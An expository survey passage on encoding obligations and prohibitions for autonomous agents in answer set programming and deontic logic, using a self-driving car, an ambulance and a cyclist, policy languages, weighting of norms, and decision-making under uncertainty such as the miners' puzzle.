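- A weak constraint such as `:~ e, not r. [1@1]` adds a cost to every answer set in which its conditions hold. The number before the @ is the weight and the number after it is the level. The solver minimises the total weight at the highest level and uses lower levels only to break ties.

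### The car in five lines

Engesser and Ciabattoni give the norm about the emergency vehicle weight 1 and the norm about the cyclist weight 2. They solve the problem by translating it into MaxSAT, another optimisation format. As an answer set program, it looks like this:

```
e.                          % fixed: an emergency vehicle approaches
c.                          % fixed: a cyclist is on the right
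{ r }.                      % choice: move right or not
:~ e, not r. [1@1, yield]   % O(r|e)
:~ c, r.     [2@1, spare]   % F(r|c)
```

The text after each % is a comment. The labels `yield` and `spare` ensure that solvers count the violations separately, because solvers count two violations as one if they have the same weight, level and label.

The program has two answer sets, {e, c} and {e, c, r}. Deleting the line `c.` gives the case without a cyclist.

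| Traffic | Cost of moving right | Cost of staying | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle and cyclist | 2 | 1 | stay |
| Emergency vehicle, no cyclist | 0 | 1 | move right |

If there is no emergency vehicle and no cyclist, both options have no penalty and the solver may return either. A designer who wants the car to keep its lane unless there is a reason to leave it can add a weak constraint against r at a lower level.

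Only the form of a line shows whether the agent controls a fact. If the programmer replaces the first three lines with `{ e; c; r }.`, the program has eight answer sets, and four of them incur no penalty. None of these four contains both the ambulance and the cyclist, so the solver resolves the conflict by removing a road user. Deleting `{ r }.` causes the opposite error. Nothing can then make r true, and the solver finds a single answer set, in which the car stays where it is. This is correct only when reviewing a recording, where the car's own behaviour is also a fact.

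The program also assumes full information. Because it uses default negation, if the sensors miss a cyclist, the program treats the cyclist as absent and the car moves right.

Two more lines add the fallback duty to stop (s) when an emergency vehicle approaches and the car does not move right:

```
{ s } :- not r.
:~ e, not r, not s. [1@1, stop]
```

Without a cyclist, moving right has a penalty of 0, staying and stopping has a penalty of 1, and staying without stopping has a penalty of 2. The car moves right, whatever its current plan was, because the program leaves r open. With a cyclist, the penalties for the same three options are 2, 1 and 2, so the car stays and stops. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that the weights hardly matter for this purpose, because with any positive weights, violating a duty and its fallback has a higher penalty than violating the duty alone.

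### When every option breaks a norm

Suppose the designer writes the two original norms as hard constraints instead:

```
:- e, not r.
:- c, r.
```

With an emergency vehicle and no cyclist, the only answer set is {e, r}, so the car correctly moves right. If a cyclist is also present, the emergency vehicle constraint rules out staying and the cyclist constraint rules out moving. No answer set remains, so the car gets no advice. An engineer could add a default action for such cases, but the default would then decide what the car does whenever the norms conflict.

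The failure comes from combining hard norms with fixed facts. If e and c were also choices, the solver would find an answer set by deleting one of them.

### Deriving the obligations themselves

The five-line program picks the best action but never derives O r or F r, so an engineer who wants to know which duties the car had must infer them from the code. Hatschka and colleagues' encoding includes obligations in the answer sets. It starts from a "common core" of rules that every program shares. For each action X that the programmer declares with `act(X)`, the solver guesses whether X is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints then eliminate answer sets in which X is both obligatory and forbidden, obligatory but not done, or forbidden but done. Weak constraints at the lowest level discourage obligations that no norm requires.

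A norm is written as a weak constraint that penalizes an answer set when the corresponding obligation is missing. "Mail the letter" becomes `:~ -O(mail). [1@2]`. The minus sign is strong negation, so the penalty applies only if the answer set contains the explicit statement that mailing is not obligatory. This encoding handles Ross's paradox. With mailing and burning declared as actions, the program has two best answer sets, which differ only in whether the agent also burns the letter. In both, mailing is obligatory and burning is not. Adding a hard constraint that nobody can both mail and burn a letter eliminates the answer set in which the agent burns it.

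The same method covers a dilemma named after Plato, in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to take a child to hospital. The duty to help the child is at level 3 and the promise is at level 2, and a hard constraint rules out doing both. The single best answer set contains the duty to help the child.

Prakken and Sergot's cottage rules need more care when they include an exception that allows a fence by the sea. Hatschka and colleagues encode the exception as a condition that disables both the ban on fences and the fallback duty to paint a fence white. When a cottage by the sea has a fence, neither of the program's two answer sets requires white paint.

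The core makes decisions harder to explain afterward because every obligation in an answer set is also fulfilled, so a violated duty can't appear there. If the ambulance and the cyclist are both present, the best answer set contains F r but not O r, and the duty to yield is reflected only in a penalty of 1. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, both duties hold. The ban on fences also disappears from the answer sets once the programmer states that there is a fence, leaving only a penalty that the owner cannot avoid.

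The encoding only partly distinguishes what the agent controls from what it doesn't. `Do(X)` stands for an action the agent takes, while `Happens(X)` can also stand for an event outside its control, such as the child's emergency. But the core doesn't stop the programmer from declaring almost anything as an action, including the state of having a white fence, or from writing `Do(have_fence).` to turn an action into a fixed fact.

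It also cannot work out what an agent controls indirectly. Hatschka and colleagues give the example "See to it that the child stays dry." The agent must avoid pouring water on the child, and may also have to keep the child indoors before it rains. The programmer has to find every such action and write constraints for it. In their Pac-Man program, they replaced the action of eating a ghost with bans on moving toward one.

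### Duties that events switch off

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* drops weights altogether. In this 2025 proposal, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues write each obligation as a hard constraint that another rule can disable. The basic form of "p is obligatory" is `:- not p.`, which eliminates every answer set without p. Their longest example concerns John, who has borrowed his friend Smith's car and has to return it:

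```
fail_to_return_car :- borrowed_car, not car_returned,
                      not fail_to_return_car.
fail_to_return_car :- borrowed_car, wrecked_car.
```

The rule on the first two lines works by being circular. If John keeps the car, the rule derives the failure exactly when the failure is not derived, which is a contradiction. John therefore cannot keep the car in any answer set unless something else establishes the failure. If the car is wrecked, the last line establishes it. The circular rule then has no effect, and `fail_to_return_car` remains in the answer set as a record.

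John also has to return the car by noon and with the battery as full as he found it. Illness excuses a late return, and lack of money excuses a low battery. A wreck excuses all three failures, because further rules derive the other two from the failure to return the car.

The method works well for exceptions that the agent doesn't choose. Being served asparagus, for example, disables the rule against eating with your fingers. The method works less well when the disabling event is the violation itself. In the paper's version of Chisholm's example, Jones's duty to go lapses once the program contains `-go`, the statement that he does not go. If the program states `-go` as a fact, the only answer set has him staying home without telling his neighbours, which is the intended result. If Jones is still deciding, the programmer instead declares going and telling as "abducibles", statements the solver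 can make true or false, much as with a choice rule. Gupta and colleagues report two admissible answer sets, one in which Jones goes and tells, and one in which he stays and does not tell. The encoding doesn't rank one above the other, so it gives Jones no reason to go, and he can cancel his duty by staying home. A weak constraint would have penalized staying home.

The programmer therefore has to state `-go` as a fact only once it is too late for Jones to leave. The method doesn't enforce this, because a programmer can declare any statement abducible, whether or not the agent controls it.

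The programmer also has to list every excuse. If a thief takes Smith's car and no rule covers theft, John can't return the car, but nothing disables his duty to return it. The program then has no answer set, just as with the autonomous car's two hard norms. To handle the conflict between the ambulance and the cyclist, the programmer would need a rule that disables the duty to yield when the cyclist is present. The autonomous car would then get the right advice, but its failure to yield would no longer count as breaking a duty.

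Gupta and colleagues also write both e → O r and O (e → r) as `:- e, not r.` They acknowledge that the formulas differ in meaning, since the first evaluates e in the present world and the second in the worlds being considered. The code no longer reflects this difference once the programmer states e as a fixed fact. If e is left open, the solver can satisfy the constraint by making e false.

### Policy languages

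Writing norms directly as constraints becomes difficult when there are many of them. Policy languages let the designer write rules in a more readable form, which a translator turns into a program. The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008, has statements such as this one for a self-driving car:

```
obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
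```

The car must stop at location L if pedestrians are crossing there. The designer can mark a rule "normally" to allow exceptions, and can say which of two such rules takes precedence. For example, an agent normally must not enter a burning room, but a rule with higher precedence lifts that obligation if the agent wears protective equipment.

AOPL relies on a separate description of the environment that distinguishes actions from fluents, which are facts whose truth can change. In this example, `stop` is an action and `pedestrians_are_crossing` is a fluent. `obl` can apply only to an action or its omission, so a designer cannot write an obligation that no pedestrians be crossing. The description also gives the effects of each action and the conditions that make it impossible, so it partly serves the purpose of Pearl's causal network.

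*A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, 2024) uses AOPL. A description may include other agents' actions, so the programmer also lists the agent's own actions, and the choice rule covers only those. Of the encodings discussed here, this one comes closest to explicitly marking what the agent controls. The policy and the choice rule both depend on the list, although the programmer still has to write it.

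Their framework also lets the controller set the agent's attitude to the policy. It sorts actions into those the policy explicitly permits, explicitly prohibits or does not mention. The controller then chooses what to rule out and what to optimise. The table omits how each attitude treats actions for which the policy's obligations and permissions conflict.

| Attitude | Never accepts | Main preferences, in order |
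|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | breached obligations, any action without explicit permission | shortest plan |
| Cautious | breached obligations, prohibited actions | most explicitly permitted actions (as a share), shortest plan |
| Pragmatic | breached obligations, prohibited actions | shortest plan, most explicitly permitted actions |
| Lazy | breached obligations | fewest prohibited actions (as a share), shortest plan |
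| Non-conforming | nothing | shortest plan |

The paranoid agent found no plan in any of eleven traffic scenarios. Traffic rules mostly forbid actions and rarely give explicit permission for an ordinary drive, so the agent's hard constraints excluded every route. The cautious agent was rewarded for permitted actions, so it sometimes performed pointless ones. In one scenario in a building with locked doors, it took ten steps where the pragmatic agent needed four, because the longer route let it unlock a door, which the policy explicitly permitted.

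*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes AgenticRei, a system of rules for how agents built on large language models use software tools and whom they contact. The paper argues that existing policy engines such as XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permissions and prohibitions. AgenticRei adds duties that follow an action, such as notifying the chief information security officer, waivers that release an agent from a standing duty under stated conditions, and rules for which policy takes precedence. A logic engine outside the language model checks every tool call and every message to another agent, so enforcement doesn't rely on the model following a written instruction. The paper supports its case with worked examples.

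A duty triggered by the agent's own past action avoids the problem with Jones. Once the agent has exported a file, it can no longer change that fact, so the duty to notify can safely take effect. A waiver resembles the wrecked car, except that the policy's author decides in advance what counts as an excuse. The policies apply to the agent's actions, namely its tool calls and messages, but the author of a duty to notify someone must still ensure that the agent has a tool to send the message.

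### Who sets the weights

In the two-norm car program, only the order of the weights matters, so any numbers that put the cyclist above the emergency vehicle lead to the same lane. When violations can add up, the sizes of the weights matter too. Suppose the designer gives the fallback duty to stop a weight of 2, and the brakes fail. The programmer's model then has no choice rule for s. With an ambulance behind and a cyclist on the right, staying carries a penalty of 3 (1 for not yielding and 2 for not stopping), while moving right carries a penalty of 2. The program therefore steers toward the cyclist, although nobody decided that a car without brakes should do so.

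A designer who accepts that "ought" implies "can" could object that a car without brakes has no duty to stop, and switch that norm off. A more general remedy is to put the norm protecting the cyclist at a higher priority level, so that no sum of lower-level violations can outweigh violating it. Engesser and Ciabattoni warn that interacting norms need carefully chosen weights. They suggest higher weights for more specific norms but leave the numbers to the designer.

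Hatschka and colleagues require only an order of importance among norms and compute the levels from it. Norms that outrank no other norm get level 2, norms that outrank only level 2 norms get level 3, and so on upward. Weights are used when several small duties together matter as much as a large one. If three duties together matter as much as a fourth, each of the three gets weight k and the fourth gets 3k. This procedure makes every pair of norms comparable, though they concede that some normative systems may contain norms that cannot be compared.

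For Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, domain experts should set the penalties together with specialists in ethics. Their extension of AOPL attaches penalty points to each rule and records which rule the agent broke, when, and at what price. They prefer this to hand-written weak constraints partly because it makes decisions easier to explain. (In the car program, a line such as `violated(yield) :- e, not r.` would provide a simple version of the same record.)

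The numbers in their traffic example are illustrative and show how hard it is to choose a scale. On the initial scale of 1 to 3, driving on while pedestrians cross carries a 3-point penalty, the same as exceeding the speed limit by 20 mph. The researchers therefore suggest raising the penalty for breaking rules that protect people to, say, 50 points. One such violation would still carry a smaller penalty than seventeen 3-point offences, so they add a hard constraint that rules out any plan with the high penalty. But this constraint can leave the agent without a plan when every option harms someone, as in the trolley problem. For those cases, they allow the agent's controllers or policymakers to replace it with a weak constraint at the highest level.

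Levels can also be too strict. In the same framework's emergency mode, travel time is at a higher level than penalty points, so no speeding penalty can outweigh even a small saving of time. On one route, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 points, while the ordinary plan takes 67 units and incurs none. In another scenario, the emergency agent drives at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, then stops for pedestrians. The speeding penalty also stops rising at 20 mph over the limit.

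Ranking goals by importance is easier to justify than setting numerical trade-offs between them. A traffic code may establish that a cyclist's safety comes before an ambulance's speed, but it is unlikely to specify how many minutes of delay equal one ignored stop sign. The choice of mode also needs a justification, since it determines whether avoiding penalties or saving time takes priority. In Tummala and Inclezan's framework, the controller enters `emergency` or `non_emergency` as a fact that the agent cannot change, so the agent cannot declare an emergency to excuse its own speeding.

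## What ought an agent to do when it is unsure of the facts?

Suppose an ambulance approaches a self-driving car from behind, and a parked van hides the space to the car's right, where there may be a cyclist. An answer set program with default negation treats any unseen cyclist as absent, so the car moves right. Engesser and Ciabattoni designed their decision problem for cases like this. It adds a logic of belief to their conditional norms, so a program can compare decisions by what the car believes as well as by what is on the road.

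### The decision problem

B p means that the car believes p. B̂ p, short for ¬B ¬p, means that the car cannot rule p out. The car's beliefs may be false, but they are never contradictory, and the car always knows what it believes and what it does not. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that this self-knowledge is a controversial assumption, but they think it is reasonable for a machine with full access to a consistent store of beliefs.

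The designer supplies three things:

- A finite set of atoms, which can be plain facts, norms or beliefs. Each atom belongs to exactly one of three groups: true whatever the agent decides, false whatever it decides, or under the agent's control.
- A constraint on the atoms that the agent sets directly, called decision atoms. It can exclude combinations such as moving left and right at once.
- The relevant norms, each with a positive whole number as its weight.

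The group under the agent's control also contains its beliefs about its own decisions, which are automatically correct.

In the car example, r is the only decision atom. The ambulance's approach (e) and both norms are fixed true, as are the car's beliefs in all three. The cyclist's presence (c) is also fixed, either true or false. To represent the hidden space, the designer lists both "the car believes there is a cyclist" and "the car believes there is no cyclist" as fixed false.

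The cost of a decision in a given state is the total weight of the norms it violates there. From this, Engesser and Ciabattoni define two measures:

- The objective cost of a decision is its cost in the actual state.
- The subjective cost is its highest cost in any state compatible with the agent's beliefs.

A decision is objectively optimal if no available decision has a lower objective cost, and subjectively optimal if the same holds for subjective cost. Subjective cost is measured in the worst case. The argument for this is that assuming the best case is unrealistic, and taking the average is unjustified when the states may not be equally likely.

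### A cyclist who may or may not be there

The weights are the same as before, 1 for O(r|e) and 2 for F(r|c). What is new is the last column.

| Decision | Cost if the space is clear | Cost if there is a cyclist | Subjective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Staying is subjectively optimal whether or not there is a cyclist, because the car has the same beliefs in both cases. It is objectively optimal only if there is a cyclist. If the space is clear, the car delays the ambulance unnecessarily, and a reviewer with a second camera angle would record a violation of O(r|e), even though the car made the best decision its beliefs allowed.

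The car's caution depends on the weights as well as the worst-case rule. If the designer swapped the two weights, moving right would have a subjective cost of 1 and staying a cost of 2, so the car would drive into the space it could not see.

### Norms about beliefs

A designer can also write the uncertainty into the norms. There are two obvious ways to make the prohibition depend on what the car believes, and they differ when the car is unsure:

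| The car's belief | Does F(r\|B c) forbid moving right? | Does F(r\|B̂ c) forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cyclist | yes | yes |
| Unsure | no | yes |
| There is no cyclist | no | no |

Only F(r|B̂ c) expresses "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". Engesser and Ciabattoni pair it with O(r|B e ∧ ¬B̂ c), "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is approaching and can rule out a cyclist". The two conditions cannot both hold, so the norms never conflict and can both have weight 1. When the car is unsure, moving right violates the prohibition and has a penalty of 1, while staying has a penalty of 0. The penalties are the same on the subjective and objective measures, even if the space is clear, so the two optima now agree.

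They agree because the duty has changed. The car drives as it did before, and the ambulance waits just as long. A car that stayed beside a clear space violated a norm under O(r|e), but not under the new wording. This reasonably avoids blaming a car for what it could not see, but it also excuses a car that never looks, because such a car can never rule out a cyclist and so never has a duty to yield.

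The logic offers no direct remedy, because it does not allow an agent to be obliged to believe something. A designer could instead make "look to the right" a decision atom and oblige the car to look when it is unsure. But each problem covers a single decision, so what the car saw would matter only in the next problem, and the current one would not count a better later choice as a reason to look.

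### Locality and truthfulness

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two measures agree under conditions that the restated example meets. A decision problem is *local* if every norm passes three tests:

- The agent either controls the norm itself or has a definite belief about whether the norm exists.
- The agent either sets the fact that the norm requires or forbids, or has a definite belief about it.
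- If the norm is conditional, its condition consists only of the agent's own beliefs, combined with "and", "or" and "not".

A problem is *truthful* if every belief the agent holds about a fixed atom is correct. The agent may still lack beliefs, as the car does about the cyclist.

In a local problem, each decision has the same cost in every state compatible with the agent's beliefs, so taking the worst case makes no difference. If the problem is also truthful, the objective and subjective costs of every decision are equal. Both results assume that at least one decision is available and that every available decision is consistent with the facts, beliefs and norms. This assumption is called a "strong but necessary promise" because the agent cannot check it from its own beliefs.

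The subjective and objective costs can agree even when a false belief leads the car to act dangerously. Suppose there is a cyclist, but the car believes there is none. The restated norms then oblige it to move right. Moving right has a cost of 0 on both measures because the norms' conditions depend only on the car's beliefs. The car could therefore hit the cyclist without violating either norm. The truthfulness condition excludes this case by assumption, although the two costs agree here without it. (They can differ if, for example, the car believes in a norm that does not exist.) For the objective measure to reflect the danger, a designer has to keep a norm such as F(r|c), whose condition is a fact about the road.

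For local problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the search for a subjectively optimal decision into weighted partial MaxSAT. Its hard and soft clauses work much like the hard and weak constraints of answer set programming, and a solver minimises the total weight of the soft clauses it leaves unsatisfied. The translation has four steps:

1. Keep the decision atoms as variables, and add the constraint on decisions as hard clauses.
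2. In each norm's violation condition, replace every other atom with "true" or "false" according to the agent's beliefs.
3. For each norm, add a variable z and hard clauses that make z true exactly when the norm is violated.
4. Add the soft clause "not z" with the norm's weight.

When the car is unsure, the violation condition of the duty to move right becomes "false", and the violation condition of the prohibition becomes r. Setting r to false satisfies every clause, while setting it to true leaves a soft clause of weight 1 unsatisfied, so the solver returns "stay".

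The translation takes polynomial time, but MaxSAT is NP-hard, so large problems may still be slow to solve. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or measured how it scales. Their proof also doesn't cover the original norms O(r|e) and F(r|c), whose conditions are facts about the road. With one choice and one unknown, a program can compare the four combinations. With many unknowns, the number of states to check can grow exponentially, and they list an extension to such problems as their next objective.

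### Facts that depend on both the car and the road

The partition has three groups of atoms, and none is for atoms that Boutilier calls influenceable, such as a collision. Let k mean that the car hits a cyclist, which happens exactly when the car moves right and a cyclist is there (c). If the designer lists k as fixed, it keeps the same value whichever lane the car chooses. If k is a decision atom, the program can move right and set k to false even when c is true. The constraint on decisions cannot prevent this, because it can mention only decision atoms, and c is not one.

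The solution is to replace k with the two parts of a conditional norm. "Do not hit a cyclist" becomes F(r|c), where the car controls r and the road determines c. This requires the designer to know which circumstances make each action harmful. For a norm about keeping a metre away from cyclists, the designer would have to list every combination of positions and speeds in which moving right brings the car too close. This list would be a small causal model, like the formula for the pupil's grade.

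An obligation can also depend on both facts the agent cannot change and its own decisions. The car has a fallback duty to stop (s) if an emergency vehicle approaches and the car does not move right, so whether O s holds depends on both conditions. The designer can leave O s out of the atoms, since the penalty for not stopping comes directly from the conditional norm. If the designer listed O s as fixed false, not moving right would be inconsistent with the norms, which would break the guarantee that every available decision is consistent.

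The agent's beliefs are similarly limited, because each one concerns a single atom. Suppose the car's radar detects one object on the right, either a cyclist or a pedestrian. The designer cannot state that the car believes exactly one is present. The worst case therefore includes both, so moving right carries two penalties even though it could incur only one. Engesser and Ciabattoni plan to allow more complex beliefs and to cover several agents who decide at the same time while reasoning about one another's intentions.

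### The miners' puzzle

Philosophers usually discuss duties under uncertainty through an example that *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) takes from Derek Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| Shaft the rescuers block | Deaths if the miners are in A | Deaths if the miners are in B |
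|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

It seems obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But it also seems true that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it follows that either the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts the first claim.

One reply is that people ought to do what is best in light of all the facts, known or not. The rescuers would then be wrong to block neither shaft. G. E. Moore defended this view by saying that we may still claim we ought to do whatever is probably best. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that this does not help the rescuers, who should block neither shaft even though they know for certain that this is not the best option in light of all the facts.

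Another reply is that people ought to do what is best in light of what they know. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this cannot account for advice. If someone who knows where the miners are says, "No, you ought to block shaft A", the adviser is disagreeing with the rescuers, not summarising their evidence. Giving "ought" an objective and a subjective sense makes both the adviser's and the rescuers' statements true, but then the two no longer disagree. Two senses would also be too few, because an adviser might know how the water will flow but not where the miners are. That adviser's "ought" would be based on neither all the facts nor the rescuers' evidence.

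Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to reject modus ponens, the rule that "if p, then q" and p together entail q. They argue that the rule fails for some ordinary conditionals, although most everyday uses of it are safe. In the terms used for norms, they keep the conditional duties but reject unrestricted factual detachment.

Engesser and Ciabattoni's framework can represent the puzzle without giving up detachment. Let m mean that the miners are in shaft A, and let a and b mean that the rescuers block A or B, with a constraint against doing both. Four weighted norms make the cost of each decision equal to the number of deaths:

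- O(a|m) and O(b|¬m), "block the miners' shaft", with weight 1 each
- F(b|m) and F(a|¬m), "do not block the other shaft", with weight 9 each

No miners die if the rescuers block the right shaft, 10 die if they block the wrong one, and 1 dies if they block neither. Blocking neither is subjectively optimal because blocking either shaft could kill all 10. Detachment still gives the rescuers a duty to block whichever shaft the miners are in. They don't know which shaft that is, but they know that their best decision will violate the duty. The conclusion that looked paradoxical therefore holds in the framework, which selects the action by worst-case deaths rather than by the detached duty.

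This is a version of the two-senses reply, so Kolodny and MacFarlane's objection about disagreement still applies to it as an account of English. The objection matters less for a program, which can treat the adviser's statement as information about m and recalculate the subjective costs.

### Averaging over the possibilities

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives obligations from expected value instead of the worst case. He follows the linguist and philosopher Daniel Lassiter, who analyses "ought" with the same kind of scale that decision theorists use for expected utility. Each world has a number for how desirable it is. For each available action, the logic keeps the worlds that could result and averages their values:

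E(action) = (sum of the values of the worlds that remain possible) ÷ (number of those worlds)

An agent ought to perform an action if no available alternative has a higher average value across the worlds it leaves possible. In the miners' puzzle, the value of a world is the number of miners saved. Blocking shaft A leaves one world with a value of 10 and one with a value of 0, for an average of 5, and blocking shaft B also averages 5. Blocking neither shaft leaves two worlds with a value of 9 each, so the agent ought to block neither.

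In a second example, Alice has to treat a patient with one of two drugs. The standard drug almost always succeeds unless the patient is allergic to it, in which case it never does. The alternative succeeds 40% of the time in either case. Alice does not know whether the patient is allergic, so the standard drug has an average value of 50 and the alternative a value of 40. She therefore ought to give the standard drug. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic, which gives the standard drug a value of 0. If Bethany tells Alice, Alice ought to give the alternative, so Bethany ought to tell her. Engesser and Ciabattoni's single decision problem has no comparable way to represent the effect of telling someone.

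Cignarale's averages give every accessible world the same weight, and he leaves probabilities to future work. Engesser and Ciabattoni consider this equal weighting unjustified, and it can produce bad advice. For example, if the alternative drug succeeded 60% of the time, it would have the better average even if only one patient in a thousand had the allergy.

The result can also depend on how finely the designer describes the possibilities. Suppose that blocking neither shaft saved six miners instead of nine. With one world for each shaft, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, so blocking neither is best. If the designer distinguishes an upper and a lower level in shaft B, two of the three possible locations are in B, so blocking B saves 20/3 miners on average, or about 6.7. Blocking B then becomes obligatory, although the rescuers have learned nothing.

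Cignarale's logic is also weak on conditional obligations. In his definition, "the agent ought to do α given φ" requires that φ hold after α and that α have the highest average, but the logic does not recalculate the averages on the assumption that φ is true. "Given that the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" is therefore false in his model, although it was one of the puzzle's most plausible premises. His axiom for negated conditions also needs a correction. It yields a duty to do α given ¬φ whenever α is possible and there is no duty to do α given φ, so it produces a duty to block shaft A given that the miners are *not* in it, which his own definition excludes. Adding the requirement that α have the highest average would repair the axiom.

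### Being able to do something without knowing how

Whether the rescuers can save all ten miners depends on the meaning of "can". Suppose the miners are in shaft A. In *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, Schwarz compares a person who would choose shaft A with Bob, who would choose B because he prefers that letter. If each tried to save the miners, the first would succeed and Bob would fail, but it is odd to conclude that only the first can save them. In Schwarz's terms, both have the "effective" ability to save the miners, since each can block shaft A, but neither has the "transparent" ability.

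Stit logicians call these causal and epistemic ability. *Doing without action types* illustrates the difference with someone who has to pick a card from a full deck that is face down. The person has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds but not the epistemic ability. In stit notation, causal ability is ◇[i]p, the formula for "agent i can see to it that p". Researchers disagree about how to express epistemic ability. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) compares two proposals:

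- Jan Broersen writes ◇K[i]p, "it is possible that i knows that it sees to it that p", where K stands for knowledge.
- John Horty and Eric Pacuit require a type of action, such as "bet on heads", that the agent knows will guarantee p.

Horty introduced action types into his account of duties because of three betting games, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, describe. A coin lies hidden on a table. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The games differ only in what the agent gets for refusing:

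| Payment for refusing | What the agent knows it ought to do, by ordinary dominance | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | gamble | It could lose the €5 |
| €10 | nothing about whether to gamble | Refusing is clearly the sensible choice |
| nothing | win | It does not know which bet will win |

Ordinary dominance compares choices separately in each situation, so the best bet is on whichever side the coin shows. In the €5 game, the agent therefore ought to gamble in both situations, and it knows that it ought to, even though either bet could lose.

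Horty solves all three puzzles by comparing types of action across the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept his solution but find that it has serious technical drawbacks. In Horty's models, agents cannot know which action they are performing. The models also require indistinguishable moments to offer the same types of action, and no finite set of axioms in his language can express this requirement.

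Their own logic has Horty's original objective "ought" and a subjective "ought" that does not use types. One action subjectively dominates another if it is at least as good in every situation the agent considers possible, and the reverse is not true. The agent subjectively ought to bring about whatever every undominated action guarantees. In the €5 game, no action dominates another, so the agent has no duty either way. In the €10 game, refusing dominates both bets, so it is obligatory. When refusing pays nothing, both bets dominate it, so the agent ought to bet but has no subjective duty to win.

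In this logic, an agent subjectively ought to do something only if it can knowingly do it, which is an epistemic version of "ought implies can". Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give the example of doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but should be excused if they do not know how. The objective duty remains, so an investigator can still record that nobody stopped the bleeding.

Ignorance is often a matter of degree, which an all-or-nothing test does not capture. *The Priority of the Epistemic* uses the term "epistemic burden" for everything that people would have to learn to achieve a goal deliberately rather than by luck. People typically do not consider options whose burden seems impossibly heavy. A doctor who could learn the right technique from a colleague in the next room has a light burden, and so has a weaker excuse than one who would need years of training.

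### Worst case, average or dominance

The three rules often disagree when applied to the same cases. The table uses the car's original norms and treats each penalty as a loss of value when calculating the average. A tie means that the rule rates the options equally, which makes each of them obligatory in Cignarale's logic.

| Case | Worst case | Average with equal weights | Subjective dominance |
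|---|---|---|---|
| Car beside a hidden space | stay | tie | no duty |
| Miners | block neither | block neither | no duty |
| Alice, before Bethany tells her | alternative drug | standard drug | no duty |
| Coin, €5 for refusing | refuse | tie | no duty |
| Coin, nothing for refusing | tie | bet | bet |

Dominance is the least informative rule. It does not rank blocking neither shaft above blocking A, because blocking A would be better if the miners were in A. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) replaces it with expected utility, which can compare a small certain loss with a large possible one. Dominance can still break ties. In the last coin game, every option's worst case is winning nothing, so the worst-case rule ranks refusing and betting equally. Dominance ranks betting higher because betting can only help.

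Worst-case and expected-value reasoning lead to different choices when the worst outcome is unlikely. If p is the probability that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, while blocking neither shaft saves nine. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore block A once p exceeds 0.9, whereas one that follows the worst-case rule will block neither unless it is certain where the miners are.

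For the car, let p be the probability of a cyclist. Moving right has an expected loss of 2p and staying has a loss of 1, so the car moves right whenever p is below one half. That would be reckless, but the problem is the weights, since 2 and 1 were chosen only to rank the norms. If endangering a cyclist is 1,000 times as bad as delaying an ambulance, the car should move right only when p is below 1 in 1,000. Kolodny and MacFarlane cite Allan Gibbard's example of the same point, in which a driver should not speed through a blind intersection even if there is very probably no car coming, but might do so if the only hazard were a mud puddle. The two cases have the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes, and differ only in the size of the possible loss.

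Under the worst-case rule, any weights that rank hitting the cyclist as the worst outcome keep the car in its lane, but the designer still has to decide when the car can treat a cyclist as ruled out. If any probability above zero counts as a possibility, the car may never make way for an ambulance. If the car may ignore probabilities below 1 in 1,000, the same threshold applies to a cyclist and a traffic cone. A designer who has measured how often the sensors miss cyclists can do better by using those error rates and realistic weights to compare the average outcomes. Without such measurements, the probabilities in that average would be invented, so the worst-case rule is safer.

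## How does the line between fixed and controllable move over time?

Engesser and Ciabattoni's decision problem covers a single choice, so its designer sorts facts into fixed and controllable only once. On the road, that sorting soon becomes outdated. A car with a free lane on its right can make way for an ambulance now, but may not be able to in two seconds if a lorry has drawn level by then. A program that plans several steps ahead has to work out which facts it can still change at each step.

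### Actions and situations

The situation calculus is a logical language for reasoning about change. John McCarthy introduced it in 1963, and Raymond Reiter later gave it the form described here. It has five main parts:

- An action is a named event, such as `move_right`.
- A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, before any action, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.
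- A fluent, as in the policy language AOPL, is a changeable fact. For example, right(s) means that the car is in the right-hand lane in situation s.
- A precondition axiom states when an action is possible. Poss(move_right, s) might hold exactly when there is space on the right in s.
- A successor-state axiom states when a fluent is true after an action.

For the car's lane, the successor-state axiom could be:

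right(do(a, s)) ↔ a = move_right ∨ (right(s) ∧ a ≠ move_left)

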